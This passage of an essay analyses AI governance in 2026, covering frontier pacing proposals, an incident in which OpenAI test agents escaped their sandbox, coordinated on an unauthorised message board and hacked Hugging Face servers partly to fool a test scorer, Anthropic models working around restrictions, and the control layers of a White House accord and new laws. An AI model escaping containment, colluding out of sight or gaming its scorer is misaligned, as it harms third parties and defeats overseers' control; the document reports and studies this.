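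He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes much else in the essay but strongly agrees with him on both points.

The fourth principle aims to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. A wait between a model's training and its use in research would give staff time to find out what it does. This wait is hard to enforce because a developer produces many partly trained versions of a model and uses them internally. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a short digital fingerprint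 of each version. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could make exceptions in emergencies, and a company that wrongly claimed its model was too weak for the rule to apply would face a penalty. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a much stricter rule in August, under which companies could do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

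The fifth principle looks like Anthropic's 2023 policy turned into law, with a threshold, required safeguards, and a stop if the safeguards are not ready. This makes sense if the old policy's problem was that it bound only one company. But a regulator would have to interpret the same ambiguous tests that Anthropic found difficult. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls to be unavoidable, but still thinks a government should have the power to block models, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks of their own work. To control the pace of AI development, he would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research. A regulator could probably count chips more easily than judge a safety argument.

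### How much time is enough

Critics who want a full stop disagree with Amodei about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. He rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if Lifland is right, no American law can provide enough time without an agreement with China. Lifland would pause as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

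Häggström (2026) goes further in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and after the November essay he revised the 50 to 85. He objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts a wait of only 14 days for Anthropic acting alone. Anyone on course to destroy the world, he argues, should delay it whatever others do. This moral argument is less persuasive to someone who believes, as Amodei does, that the world is more dangerous if Anthropic stops than if it continues.

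### What one company can do alone

Anthropic can protect its own model without anyone's permission, so it has little reason to leave the first step to others. It also knows the most about the model and bears most of the burden of waiting. If the model's weights are easy to steal, a six-week delay to secure them helps even if no rival does the same.

Anthropic can also influence other companies by example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. There is some evidence of wider influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But they mostly took up the practice of writing policies, and Anthropic has since given up the hardest part of its own. Mowshowitz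 adds that a company that stays at the front to set an example also makes its rivals race faster, and he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate as a "top".

No single company can slow the whole industry. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between developers are legally difficult and need government support. A company also cannot negotiate with China or penalise a rival that ignores an evaluator.

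Amodei is therefore right to leave these steps to governments, provided that governments know they are responsible for them and can act. The US government may already have more power than the slow progress of legislation suggests. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's. Amodei wants the law to give the government clear authority to block a model and to define a procedure that prevents officials from deciding arbitrarily or in secret.

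## Staff warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

Anthropic's leaders chose to delay a model themselves, but at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it was employees who asked for more care. Months before OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives with worries that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article of 29 September.

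The Times saw the emails, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the two employees, who spoke anonymously. Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing staff messages and users' chats, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their findings. According to a summary attached to another reprint, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the company responded that it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on the problems people report.

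### What happened in July

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It ran them as *agents*, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

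OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had been in contact on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack. Once the attack gathered pace on 11 July, more than 90% of the 533 agents then using the board quickly took part, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised the activity as out of bounds.

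In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as trying to steal the answers to the test. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, because many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the scorer. A developer that believed the first explanation might have hidden the answers better without addressing why the agents attacked.

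The three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company for the work. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repairs. The evidence about who at OpenAI knew of the danger beforehand therefore comes from the company and from what staff told reporters.

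### What staff knew, and when

Some employees had complained about security since before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on five people familiar with the matter, reports that they raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. One reason was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

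OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted code repositories, and that its main repository does not contain the models' weights. This answers part of the complaint about access. A spokesperson also said that the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job", but this is a less convincing reply to the complaint that it had acted too late.

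The most precise dates come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The table adds them to the two newspapers' accounts.

| Date | What people knew | Who could act | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since before late 2022 | Staff thought outsiders could easily obtain company secrets | Senior leaders, the board | Left some staff convinced that speed came first |
| Months before July 2026 | Two employees thought monitoring during tests was inadequate | Executives | Replied that the tests had to proceed quickly |
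| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team, and anyone it told | Did not get the significance across to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and noticed the message board | On-call staff | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Security staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Security leaders | Repaired the service and resumed the tests |
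| 17 July | OpenAI learned that someone had broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI's security staff | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to connect the break-in to OpenAI's agents | Security staff, executives | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

The on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or understand its significance. Gogoll described this kind of divided knowledge, but here each group had seen part of the same event, and they could have combined what they knew in a phone call. In August OpenAI said that it was still reviewing the practices behind its response.

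The decision to resume testing on 7 July mattered more than the decision of 27 June, though the earlier one seems the more obvious mistake. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests that began on 8 July. Security staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about, but within a day agents had found another way out. Such repairs are the normal response to a technical fault, but the models had also been learning to look for ways round their restrictions during training in May and June. People who understood what the internal team had seen in May would have had reason to question the model as well as the software around it.

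Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own systems and announced it on 16 July. So it knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

### How much the warnings prove

After a disaster, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This *hindsight bias* makes an ignored email look far more decisive than it did when it arrived. Known warnings are also a skewed sample, because reporters search for them after something has gone wrong, and hardly anyone writes about an alarming email when no disaster follows.

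Suppose a company runs 100 tests and staff warn against 40 of them. Four tests end in a serious incident, and staff had warned against all four. A reporter who investigates the incidents will find an ignored warning each time, but the other 36 tests that staff warned against ended without a serious incident. A manager who had stopped all 40 would have been wrong 90% of the time.

The warnings can still be useful. In the same example, the chance of an incident is 10% when staff warn and zero when they do not. If heeding a warning would prevent the incident, it is worthwhile whenever the incident would do more than ten times as much harm as the delay. Halting a test for a day while someone checks the logs does little harm, so a company should be willing to do it even for warnings that usually prove mistaken. Cancelling a product is expensive and needs better evidence.

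Judging how reliable OpenAI's staff were would require a count of all their warnings, including those that came to nothing. Without that count, the content of each warning is a better guide, and by that standard the oldest ones are weak evidence. The employees in the Reuters story feared that outsiders would break into OpenAI, but the July incident involved OpenAI's own AI agents getting out. Their fears better fit a case from October, when federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

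The two employees' emails, which complained about monitoring during tests, were much more accurate. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that automated monitors read the models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may also benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods. Still, the employees had identified a gap that OpenAI could have closed with monitors it already had.

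Hindsight bias matters least for the signals of May and June, because these were observations of agents already doing things they should not have been able to do. Even so, the people on call had an innocent explanation, since the test was supposed to make models hack and they expected to see hacking. The scale of what followed was not obvious to specialists either. One of the three outside investigators published a personal account in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

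OpenAI seems to have been unsure how much blame to accept. In its technical report, it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have".

### Who made the decisions

Employees told the New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. These details come from *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), an account of the Times article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They do not show that either Brockman or Stuckey answered the two emails, or that anyone told them about the message board in May.

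In August, Thibault Sottiaux, an executive who oversees product development, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, AsiaOne reports. He has since taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. An executive who controls engineers can assign them to security work directly, while a security chief who has to ask product teams for help may be turned down when a launch is near. But Sottiaux now has to weigh security against the products he is responsible for.

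OpenAI stated in its first disclosure and the updates to it that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls and their effect, and that the company would go through the findings with the committee. All of this concerns the period after the break-in. The disclosure does not mention the committee receiving the earlier warnings, asking for changes or ordering anything to stop. In Bovens's terms, the committee was a forum to which executives explained themselves, but the public record does not show what it asked or concluded.

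The staff had thus deferred to people with the authority to act, as most companies tell employees to do. The executives had a reason to leave things as they were, because they had a release date to meet. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. He was describing the collective action problem from an employee's perspective, but competition is a poor excuse in this case. Running existing monitors on a hacking test would have reduced OpenAI's lead only slightly, and would have protected the company whatever its rivals did.

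### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to the attack. By 23 July it had shut down work on the family of research models involved, except for one version that it found and stopped six days later. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage.

OpenAI imposed broader restrictions in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, on models it meant to release, the company paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company said the break-in was not its only reason. It had also determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the framework's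 "critical" threshold for hacking ability. According to 凤凰网, by the end of September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced model and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

These halts were early action against the next incident, and OpenAI acknowledged that they brought significant costs and delays to its research. Months earlier, executives had kept the tests moving to protect a release date. Judging by those delays, that decision probably saved much less time than the company later lost, though the executives could not have known that then.

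The new rules for responding to alarms may matter more in the long run. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. This provides much of what the two employees had said was missing. The company has also promised clearer rules on who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

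On 27 June the test continued because nobody on call saw a need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, a severe alert of that kind would stop the test unless somebody could show that it was harmless. The rule also addresses the volunteer's dilemma by settling beforehand who must act. Its weakness is that OpenAI can relax its own rule, as Anthropic did with its testing deadlines, and a run of false alarms before a launch would create pressure to do so.

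On 2 November OpenAI announced that outside researchers from Cathedral Systems would work with its teams in a security "sprint", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and California sued it in November.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why.

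OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done, according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says that he took care to remove sensitive details from material he shared, and he believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

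Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people who have embarrassed it. Outsiders cannot judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. OpenAI could make its account easier to believe by describing the type of information involved without revealing its contents.

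The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

Fear of dismissal could do harm even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees. Staff who do not know exactly which conversation got a colleague dismissed will avoid many that the company would have permitted. In Diekmann's game with six people, the chance that nobody reports a flaw rises from 19% to 44% when the loss from reporting it doubles from a quarter to half of the loss if nobody does. The fear is also a reason to care about legal protection for whistleblowers, since the employees who described the ignored emails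 were not authorised to talk to reporters.

Outside investigators depend on such conversations too. Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during a very busy period. Staff may prefer to check every answer with a lawyer when the next investigators come, which would slow an inquiry even if nobody was hiding anything.

### The same problem at other developers

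Models from developers other than OpenAI also escaped control during tests. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real-world systems, and 凤凰网 also names Google.

In a further account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

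In July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system treated the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observations and the day the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The two delays are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI staff had noticed something within days but the information did not spread. In both cases, an outside organisation was dealing with the consequences before the developer told it where they came from.

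Several developers have therefore failed to contain and watch their models, but the evidence that executives brushed aside explicit warnings from staff concerns only OpenAI. The companies may really differ, or more of OpenAI's employees may simply have talked to reporters. Disclosure also distorts the comparison, because a developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. For that reason, Anthropic's willingness to report a spam message to the police counts in its favour, even though the report came late.

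## The 2026 White House accord and its four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, promising that the company would check its models more thoroughly. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings from staff. Donald Trump also signed the accord, as did Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The document has one page of text and one of signatures. It uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Trump prefers the term and ordered federal agencies to use it that day.

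The signatories agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits for frontier models and to meet regularly to establish safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 pledges but not this accord. But the accord improves on those pledges in one way, by setting out who should check whom inside each company.

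### What each layer does

The tasks and reporting lines in this table come from Mascellino's description of the accord. The other two columns are based on normal company practice, since the accord seems to leave appointments and powers to companies.

| Layer | Task | Who appoints it | Whom it reports to | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment | Management | The board committee | Whatever management allows |
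| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find | Management | The board committee | Whatever management allows |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | The company, which hires it | The board committee | Nothing directly |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three and ensure that the company fixes problems | The board | The full board | A release, if the board backs it |

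The internal controls cover risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. This is the only part of the accord that concerns a result, so a company could set up all four layers and still break its promise if a model hacked a computer system. Mascellino notes that three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had already disclosed such incidents.

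If executives ignore the people who run the controls, the checking team should notice that nobody has fixed the problem. Both groups probably depend on the same executives for their pay and promotion, so it matters that their reports also go to the board committee. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI's on-call staff had no such route in June, though they would not have used it because they saw no need to stop the test.

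The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different roles. An auditor typically checks whether a company followed its procedures, while an evaluator such as METR studies the model. Embedded evaluators could do both. A company that wants to avoid unexpected findings may prefer an auditor. In either case, the company chooses and pays its own examiner, who may have to apply standards that the six companies wrote together.

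If management ignores the auditor, the auditor can go to the board committee, but the accord gives it no regulator to turn to. INPO's inspectors could turn to the nuclear regulator, and at Peach Bottom they needed to.

The board committee has the most power, because a board can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. Its independence offers less protection where one person controls the board, as at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. The accord makes no one outside the company responsible for noticing if a committee fails to act on a report. OpenAI already had a board safety committee when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

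### A failed test a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next Friday. Today a test shows the model escaping from its isolated environment in 3 of 200 runs.

1. *Internal controls.* The staff running the test record the failure and tell the executive in charge of the launch. The executive keeps the date, orders an extra monitor and asks for a proper repair within a month.
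2. *Checking team.* The team confirms that the test detected the escapes and that the new monitor is running. It lists the underlying problem as unresolved and sends its report to the board committee.
3. *External auditor.* If the auditor visits twice a year, it will probably hear of the failure after the release. If it happens to be there that week, it may well conclude that the control worked, because the test caught the problem.
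4. *Board committee.* The committee receives the reports and must ensure that the company fixes the problem. If it next meets in three weeks, the public will have been using the model for two.

Everyone in this example has done what the accord asks, but the model still comes out on time with a known fault. The checking team and the auditor examine the controls, which worked. Outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar weakness.

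A company could close this gap with a rule that a serious finding blocks the release until the repair is finished or the board committee votes to go ahead. The committee would then have to meet before Friday. At present, the release goes ahead unless someone intervenes, and each of the four groups can reasonably expect another to do so.

Four layers also give less protection if they all rely on the same information. Suppose each layer overlooks a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If the layers work independently, the chance that all four overlook it is $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or about 1 in 600. If the last three only read what the first one writes, they can't find a flaw that it missed, and the chance is at least 20%. If an auditor runs its own tests on the model, the chance falls to $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, even if the other two layers add nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests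 that companies will get most of the benefit of an outsider by letting it test the model, and little by showing it their paperwork.

### Three readings of "responsible"

One sentence of the accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. This assigns a duty to act before harm occurs, the first of the three senses of responsibility that people tend to confuse. It does much less to establish the other two, since the company explains itself only to its own board and faces no new liability under the accord if it fails.

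The duty also covers only a company's own technology. That is adequate for a flaw that a developer can find and fix by itself, such as a test environment that leaks. But it doesn't address the collective action problem, because no signatory is responsible for how fast the six of them are racing. The regular meetings on standards might help. But a developer will be more willing to hold back if it can see its rivals doing the same, and under the accord the auditors report their findings to each company's own directors, not to its competitors or the public.

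David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and gave Trump the credit, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Both views can be true, since a company can accept a duty that nobody has yet found a way to enforce. Trump compared the accord to "a constitution", although it has no courts, penalties or procedure for resolving disputes.

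Critics say the government has handed the task back to the companies. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* notes that the signing came as calls for tighter guardrails grew. Basu sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and says it makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far.

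Critics are right that the accord gives the government no duty to check anything. A government can make companies responsible for safety and still be responsible for checking that they achieve it, as it is with airlines. But the criticism is too strong when applied to federal policy as a whole, because the government had spent the summer getting more involved in testing models.

### Federal testing before release

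In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's successor to the US AI Safety Institute, would lead the assessment of the models' abilities and security before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the earlier institute.

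Trump then hesitated to go further. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that Trump postponed a White House ceremony in May because he had concerns about a planned AI policy, then signed a similar executive order on AI oversight without a ceremony on 2 June, less than two weeks later. That month the government also took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, which showed that it could act against a developer when it wanted to.

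Companies were confused about the rules. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House to settle them. The meeting produced a voluntary framework under which the government can review frontier models. Testing can reportedly take up to 30 days before a model's release. Officials did not publish the framework. Smaller developers objected to the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

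There is a decent argument for keeping some details of the framework private, since publishing test questions about weapons could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But those risks do not justify hiding which models the framework covers, who decides that a result is bad enough to matter, or what happens next. A small developer cannot prepare for a review without knowing the threshold, and the public cannot tell whether officials have done their part.

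The testing arrangements and the accord could make up for each other's weaknesses. Federal testers examine a finished or nearly finished model, and they work for a government that can put pressure on the company. The accord's layers also cover training and internal use, where OpenAI's agents escaped. In the failed-test example, federal testers might have had the model for three weeks by the time it escaped. But the accord, as reported, does not require the company to tell them about the escape, and the auditor does not report to them either. A duty to report serious findings to the federal testers would add little work, and would give the auditor someone else to tell if the board ignored it.

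### Trump's position on rules

The administration has consistently preferred voluntary arrangements with companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June fact sheet, lists among Trump's achievements the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies", a plan to strip away onerous regulations, and an executive order against the compliance costs of differing state laws. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

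The usual reason for this preference is competition with China. The argument is that if American companies must slow down and Chinese companies don't have to, the rules only change who builds dangerous AI first. An agreement with China would be the obvious solution, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected such calls within days of signing the accord, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He may doubt that anyone could verify an agreement, which is a serious difficulty. Still, declining to negotiate leaves unsolved the collective action problem that his government cites.

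On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. But he had given little sign of wanting rules for it to enforce. Basu reports that Trump vowed on the morning of the accord not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, and Mascellino notes that he has pushed back on calls for new safety rules. The four layers fit that position because no official enforces them.

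### The first deadlines

The companies set a timetable for the accord in December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (listed this time instead of xAI, also Musk's) agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

This makes the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges were. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company that falsely claimed to have one would give the Federal Trade Commission an unusually clear case of deception. The order of the dates is less reassuring, because companies will choose their auditors before they settle the standards the auditors will apply. The early contracts may therefore determine how much access an auditor gets. A deadline without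 a penalty is also easy to miss. Six of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments published nothing.

The signatories accepted in the accord that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and they committed to the measures whether or not that happened. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. In December, however, the companies were still agreeing to dates voluntarily.

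The administration's existing legislative proposal would not give the accord an enforcer. As summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), it would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws. Congress had not enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July. If Congress did so while the four layers remained voluntary, companies could lose some of their current binding duties and keep only those they had chosen for themselves. A law could make the layers binding without creating a new agency. It could require auditors to send serious findings to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests the models, and specify who in the government may then order a company to wait.

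## Laws that assign duties before harm occurs

Under the White House accord, no official checks whether a company has acted on a bad test result. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written some of the same duties into law and given officials the power to seek or impose fines. They borrowed heavily from companies' existing voluntary safety frameworks, and as a result much of what each company must do still depends on what it has promised.

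### What is in force in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She had objected that the original would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the act close to California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, KPMG (2026) reports.

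The EU's AI Act, which has no comparable statute in Britain, covers far more than frontier models, and its parts take effect at different times. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A week before that date, an amending law postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

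The table draws on the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and, for the EU, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces part of the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary way to meet compulsory duties, and a developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The label *own policy* marks duties for which the company writes the standard itself.

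| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Same | Presumed covered above $10^{25}$ operations |
| Companies covered | Main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | No revenue threshold, simpler duties for small firms |
| Before release | Publish test results in summary, follow the safety framework (*own policy*) | Same | Judge the risks acceptable (*partly own policy*), send the EU's AI Office a full report |
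| Risks from internal use | Send the state a summary every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Assess and reduce them throughout development and use |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, and an office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through the AI Office |
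| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Staff who raise concerns | Ban on retaliation, anonymous internal channel, right to sue | No section on this | Commitment not to retaliate, confidential channel to the AI Office |

EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. In California the same developer risks $1 million per violation, less than it might earn by releasing a model a day early. California and New York also require smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents, but neither law sets a penalty for those that don't.

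### Companies that write their own standard

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, security and internal use. The law does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or what safeguards they require, so a company that continues training past a certain threshold breaks the law only if it had promised to stop there.

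This fixes one weakness of the voluntary commitments, because an attorney general can now enforce them, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also weaken a framework, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February 2026, if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The most useful check may be the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which applies whatever the framework contains.

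New York's wording is slightly stricter. A company there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while a company in California must describe how it "approaches" them. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, call the differences between the two laws minor but meaningful and consider the convergence more important.

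The EU Code leaves companies less freedom. A company that signs it also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, but these must normally include measurable levels of capability and a safety margin. The company must justify its criteria and send the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is similar to Anthropic's original promise to pause, but an official who disagrees with the company's judgement can order it to reduce the risk.

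### The bill that California's governor vetoed

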